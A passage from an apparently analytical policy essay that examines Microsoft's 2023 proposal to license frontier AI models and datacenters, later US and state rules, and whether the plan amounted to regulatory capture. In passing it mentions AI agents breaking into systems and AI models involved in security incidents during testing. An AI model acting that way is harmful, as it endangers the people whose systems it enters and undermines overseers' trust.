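The rule would require checks on every foreign customer, including those with no interest in AI, but not on American customers. Microsoft had proposed checks in sensitive cases, regardless of the customer's nationality. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and by then Trump had revoked one of the two orders behind it.

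California's SB 1047 came closer to Microsoft's datacenter plan. An operator of a large computing cluster would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, ask about the customer's business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep records. The operator would also have needed the ability to shut down the customer's computing promptly, but would not have needed a license to open for business.

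Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. His objection resembled IBM's argument for regulating the uses of AI. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, left out the duties for operators of computing clusters.

**The 2026 chip rule.** Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required a license for advanced AI chips if they are for datacenters that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule addresses the gap that Egan and Heim had described three years earlier. Like Microsoft's plan, it treats the datacenter as a control point, but the license concerns who gets the computing power. It doesn't require the operator to guard models against theft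 or be able to stop a dangerous one. In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a broader draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported.

| Microsoft's 2023 proposal | Nearest law or rule by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| License to release a highly capable model | No license; disclosure in the EU and California, and from 2027 in New York and Illinois; audits in Illinois from 2028 |
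| Advance notice of large training runs | EU notice within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that a model will reach it |
| License to operate an AI datacenter | US export license for chips in datacenters that serve Chinese companies |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | US rule for foreign customers, proposed in 2024 and not final in March 2025 |
| Safety brakes in critical infrastructure | EU stop-button requirement for high-risk systems |

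### What happened in 2026 without a license?

In 2026 the US government tried to control the release of frontier models without a licensing law. On May 5, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced that several developers had agreed to give it early access to new models, according to the consultancy EY. On June 2, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which set up a voluntary review before release. The administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation. The final order requires neither a license nor mandatory clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service.

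That same month, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). According to Smith, officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI at first limited the models to partners the government had vetted. Fable 5 was back online in early July, and OpenAI set the public launch of GPT-5.6 for July 9.

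These events show that a government can stop a release without a licensing system, at least for a time. But Anthropic and OpenAI went through different procedures within weeks of each other, and officials published no standard for either. They also did not disclose who could count as a trusted partner or which models they would review next. Nolan reported that legal experts doubted the action against Anthropic would have survived in court, because export controls were not designed for models that people reach over the internet. Politicians in Europe and Canada took the episode as a warning against depending on American technology.

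A license like the one Microsoft proposed would have moved the decision to before the release and given it a clearer legal basis. It might not have made the decision more predictable, since Microsoft had set no standard for refusal. An agency with a vague standard could have held back the same models and left developers guessing at its reasons too. The European approach instead lets developers release models freely but gives a regulator an explicit power to seek their withdrawal.

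In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would go further than requiring a license. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), but it has not become law. Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The license requirement for chips in datacenters serving Chinese companies took effect the same day.

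## Was the proposal an attempt at regulatory capture?

Microsoft stood to gain from the system it proposed. In May 2023 it ran the datacenters where OpenAI trained its models, sold access to those models and built them into its own products. Under its plan it would also have been one of the licensed datacenter operators that developers of highly capable models could rent from. This invites the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests over the public's.

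Self-interest alone doesn't meet that definition. A looser one, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, covers any process "through which special interests affect state intervention". By that standard Microsoft's paper was an attempt at capture, as is any company's letter to a regulator. The narrower definition requires showing that the rules would have left the public worse off, but not that Microsoft acted in bad faith. As *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, capture "need not be a corrupt" process.

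### Why would a company ask for regulation?

The usual starting point is a 1971 article in which the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. According to Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though the idea is now closely identified with him. He reasoned that the state can compel, forbid, tax and pay in ways that companies can't. An industry might therefore seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, help keeping prices up, or control over the products that customers buy instead of its own (substitutes) or alongside them (complements).

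A license limits new competitors. The datacenter rule also involves complementary products, because Microsoft sold both AI models and the computing power needed to train them.

Stigler's rule is too sweeping to settle whether the proposal was regulatory capture. An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, says that he "overclaims". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a more moderate version by the economist Sam Peltzman. A regulation can improve safety and still favor large firms. Drug companies must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that new drugs are safe and effective, which established companies can afford more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost drove many smaller banks out of business. So licenses might still have been worth having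 even if they would have helped Microsoft.

### Would licenses raise rivals' costs?

If the testing, security and legal work for a model license cost $5 million, it would add 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but 50 percent to the cost of a $10 million run. An established developer can gain an advantage even though it pays the same amount, because the expense is a greater burden on its smaller rivals.

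Microsoft answers that only a few models would need a license. A company spending $10 million would probably fall below the threshold and pay nothing. This answer is convincing for most startups but less so for one trying to catch up with the leaders. That startup would have to meet the conditions for the first time, and wait for approval, before its best model earned any money. Microsoft could wait more easily because it had income from Office and Windows.

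Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was an early critic. In a May 2023 essay on Microsoft's framework, he wrote of a coming battle over "computational control". According to a TIME magazine summary of his views, reproduced in R Street's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, licensing could stifle innovation, catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and China might not follow the same rules. That fall, on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer urged Congress to set aside new AI agencies and licensing schemes and deal with AI in smaller pieces.

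These are mostly arguments that licensing would burden everyone, not that it would favor Microsoft. The point about China even suggests the opposite, because if Chinese developers stayed outside the system, an American license would have burdened OpenAI but not some of its competitors.

Open-weight models make the charge of regulatory capture harder to rebut. A customer who can download a good model has less reason to pay Microsoft for access to GPT-4. The datacenter rule left little room for such models, so it could have removed a class of competitors.

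In November 2024, Microsoft argued for open-source models in *AI for startups*, a joint statement with the heads of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Nadella, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The statement said that open-source models increase choice, that startups can adapt them to their own needs, and that more people can check them for vulnerabilities. These arguments applied equally in May 2023, when Microsoft proposed the datacenter rule without an exemption for open-weight models.

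Google's position makes it harder to argue that large companies would obviously benefit from licensing. Google trained frontier models and ran a large cloud business, so it could probably have obtained both licenses. Yet Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported that in May 2023 Google wanted existing "sectoral regulators" to update their rules for AI. Google also suggested that those regulators report regularly on gaps in the law, which could have led to a new agency later.

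Google may have judged that the burden of a license would outweigh the protection it offered, or expected Microsoft and OpenAI to have more say in the rules. Google's own plan was also self-interested, since it would have shielded companies that worked together on safety research from antitrust law. IBM also opposed a new agency, so the industry had no single position for a government to adopt.

### Would datacenter licenses steer business to large clouds?

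Google, Amazon and Microsoft hold two-thirds of the world market for cloud computing, according to the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* argues that control over computing infrastructure, data, models and distribution gives established firms the means and the motive to stifle competitors. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* says the three companies also have better access to data, talent and customers than smaller cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave. A costly license could have increased their advantage over these smaller companies.

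Microsoft's plan also had a less obvious advantage for cloud companies. The duty to report large training runs would have required Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, to track the size and timing of its other customers' next models.

Microsoft had two replies to the claim about steering: other operators could qualify for a license, and developers could build their own datacenters. Later events suggest that large companies, at least, had a choice. In May 2025, Altman told a Senate committee that a site under construction in Abilene, Texas, would be the world's largest for AI training, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI was developing it with Oracle, although its partnership with Microsoft had begun as exclusive. Companies that can finance such a site can presumably afford to meet security standards, but a university or a small cloud company might not be able to. The license would probably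 have protected large operators as a group from small ones, without guaranteeing Microsoft any particular customer.

In February 2024 Microsoft published its AI Access Principles. It promised to let customers move their AI work and data from Azure to another provider easily, and to expand its infrastructure for both proprietary and open-source models, Computer Weekly reported. Microsoft could withdraw these promises. A government could have made them binding by requiring every licensed operator to serve qualified developers on equal terms, but Microsoft's blueprint did not include this condition.

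Scholars of monopoly also analyze AI by layers of the technology stack, but they propose different remedies. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) found market concentration within and across several layers, and argued that policy should address it directly. Equitable Growth's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* lists ways for a government to do so, including building a public cloud to compete with private ones, setting standards that make it easier to switch providers, and subsidizing chip factories.

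Microsoft considered licensing practical because there were few advanced datacenters, but these scholars see that small number as the problem. An agency that depends on supervising a few large operators has a reason to keep the number small, even if nobody lobbies it. A government could still combine the two approaches by licensing private datacenters and running a public one. Microsoft supported more computing resources for academics and nonprofits, but that falls well short of a public competitor to Azure.

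### Who would decide which models are covered?

The last part of the charge is that companies that help write the threshold will write it in their own favor. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is prone to this because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise ask for help from the companies that have it.

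In 2023, an agency that wanted to test models for dangerous biological knowledge would have needed advice from the developers of the best models. OpenAI could have recommended its own tests in good faith, because it knew them best, and its competitors would have had to meet a standard built around GPT-4. The agency might also have set the licensing threshold just above the models already on sale, which would have exempted existing products but required the next challenger to get a license.

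Microsoft proposed neither a number nor a list of tests, so it can reply that the text gave it no advantage. But this left the most valuable decision to a later, more technical stage, where fewer outsiders take part. A government with its own evaluators is a better protection against capture. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes the company's collaborations with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and with AI safety and security institutes. These collaborations give government evaluators access to knowledge they need, and also give Microsoft some influence over how they test.

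Personal ties raise a similar concern. Smith introduced the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak on his podcast, Tools and Weapons, as an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. Smith has since said that Britain should lead on AI rules because of its AI Security Institute, which Sunak's government founded. Sunak is no longer in office, and these ties are not evidence that the institute favors either company.

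For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly about a different danger from the one in the charge against Microsoft. They feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. When asked how companies influence policy, 15 mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, and 10 influence over academic research.

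An interview study of this size can identify routes of influence worth investigating, but it can't measure how often companies succeed or establish what Microsoft intended. Microsoft's 2023 launch of a detailed plan in Washington, while Congress was still deciding what to regulate, can fairly be described as agenda-setting. But the experts feared weak rules, and Microsoft's request for a strict license doesn't fit that concern well. By their standard, the industry's 2025 campaign for light regulation is more worrying.

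### What did Microsoft ask for later?

In 2023 Microsoft supported some rules that could have been expensive for it. Smith testified to the Senate in September that Congress should replace Section 230 with approaches better suited to AI. That law shields online services, including several that Microsoft runs, from liability for much of what their users post. In June, Smith had also offered the five-point blueprint as a contribution to the debate over the EU's AI Act.

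By November 2024 the emphasis had changed. In their joint statement, Nadella and colleagues wanted regulation only where its benefits outweighed its costs, with a focus on bad actors who misuse AI. They wrote that rules should avoid "new barriers to business formation" and protect open source. They didn't mention licenses. Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that they might not agree on everything, so the omission may have been a compromise. Still, requiring a license to release a model is hard to reconcile with a preference for regulating its application and misuse.

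Smith returned to the Senate in May 2025, beside the heads of OpenAI, the chipmaker AMD and CoreWeave. All four urged a hands-off approach, according to Tech Policy Press. *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025), his written testimony, was still organized around the technology stack, now simplified to three layers, but this time he used it to explain what the government should do for the industry.

| Layer | Microsoft's request in 2023 | Microsoft's request in 2025 |
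|---|---|---|
| Applications | Apply existing law | Train workers to use AI and adopt it in government |
| Models | License the most capable ones | Fund basic research and open government data to developers |
| Infrastructure | License AI datacenters | Speed up permits, modernize the power grid and train electricians |

Smith still supported one part of the datacenter plan, security standards for datacenters that use exported American chips, to keep the chips from reaching China. He opposed limits on the number of chips that countries such as Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates could buy. Both positions suited Microsoft, which was spending more than $80 billion that year on AI infrastructure and building it in more than 40 countries. The company could meet security standards, but a fixed limit on chips would constrain it no matter how much it spent.

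Smith's remarks on regulation in 2026 were mixed. In February, he told a summit in India that AI companies don't need laws to do the right thing on matters such as child safety and the future of work (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). In July, after the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, he told Nolan that frontier models do need assessment before release. He objected to "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and wanted a government that could act without being heavy-handed. He also argued on commercial grounds that foreign customers won't buy American services unless they are confident of continued supply.

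In October he came close to the 2023 plan again. Smith told the BBC that AI was subject to fewer safety rules than a washing machine, and he proposed three measures, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*:

1. AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure should have an emergency brake, both at the company that runs the model and in the cloud.
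2. The law should require incident reports, and companies should tell the victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems.
3. Government evaluators should sign off on frontier models before release.

Smith called the third measure the most important and said that voluntary pledges were no longer enough. If developers can't release a model without a sign-off, the sign-off is effectively a license. The brake in the cloud also repeats an idea from 2023, but neither Constantin nor The Jerusalem Post's *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns* reported any request to license datacenters, the part of the original plan with the most direct benefit for Microsoft as a cloud company.

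### Which explanation fits?

If Microsoft had mainly wanted to lock out competitors, we would expect it to have kept asking for licenses, above all for datacenters. Instead, it stopped arguing for them publicly in 2024 and 2025, and signed a statement in favor of open-source models, the competitors that licensing threatened most. The statement came out a few days before the 2024 election, when nobody knew who would be making policy, which makes it less likely that Microsoft dropped the request because it had little chance of success.

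A steady concern about safety doesn't explain Microsoft's behavior well either. Models became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, which by Microsoft's original reasoning strengthened the case for licensing, but Smith asked for electricians and faster permits instead.

The political mood explains the timing better. Microsoft proposed licenses when senators were asking for them, and joined the rest of the industry in opposing heavy regulation when Republicans controlled Washington. It called for government approval again after AI models were involved in security incidents during testing, which Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026) gives as the background to Smith's appeal. But the political mood doesn't explain why Microsoft asked for more regulation than Google did in the same month of 2023, or why Smith called for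 mandatory approval in October 2026, just after the Trump administration chose a voluntary system.

Microsoft's changing business may explain some of the rest. According to another ProMarket essay, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, now treats AI models as a complement to the computing power and tools that Microsoft sells. When models are cheap and interchangeable, customers have more to spend on that computing power and those tools. Microsoft did something similar with personal computers when it licensed MS-DOS to every manufacturer and let them compete on price. A company with this strategy wants many models on its cloud, so it has less reason to support a license that would reduce their number. The same license would have threatened Microsoft less in 2023, when its position depended heavily on OpenAI. But this explanation is too flexible, because a commercial motive can be found for almost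 any position Microsoft might have taken.

Speeches and testimony are also weak evidence of motive, because a company risks little by making them. Lobbying over a bill's text is stronger evidence. California's SB 1047, for example, contained duties for datacenter operators much like the ones Microsoft had proposed. A company that wanted those duties for safety would have supported them even if they came with a requirement to treat rival developers equally, while one that wanted protection from competition would have tried to keep the duties and remove the requirement.
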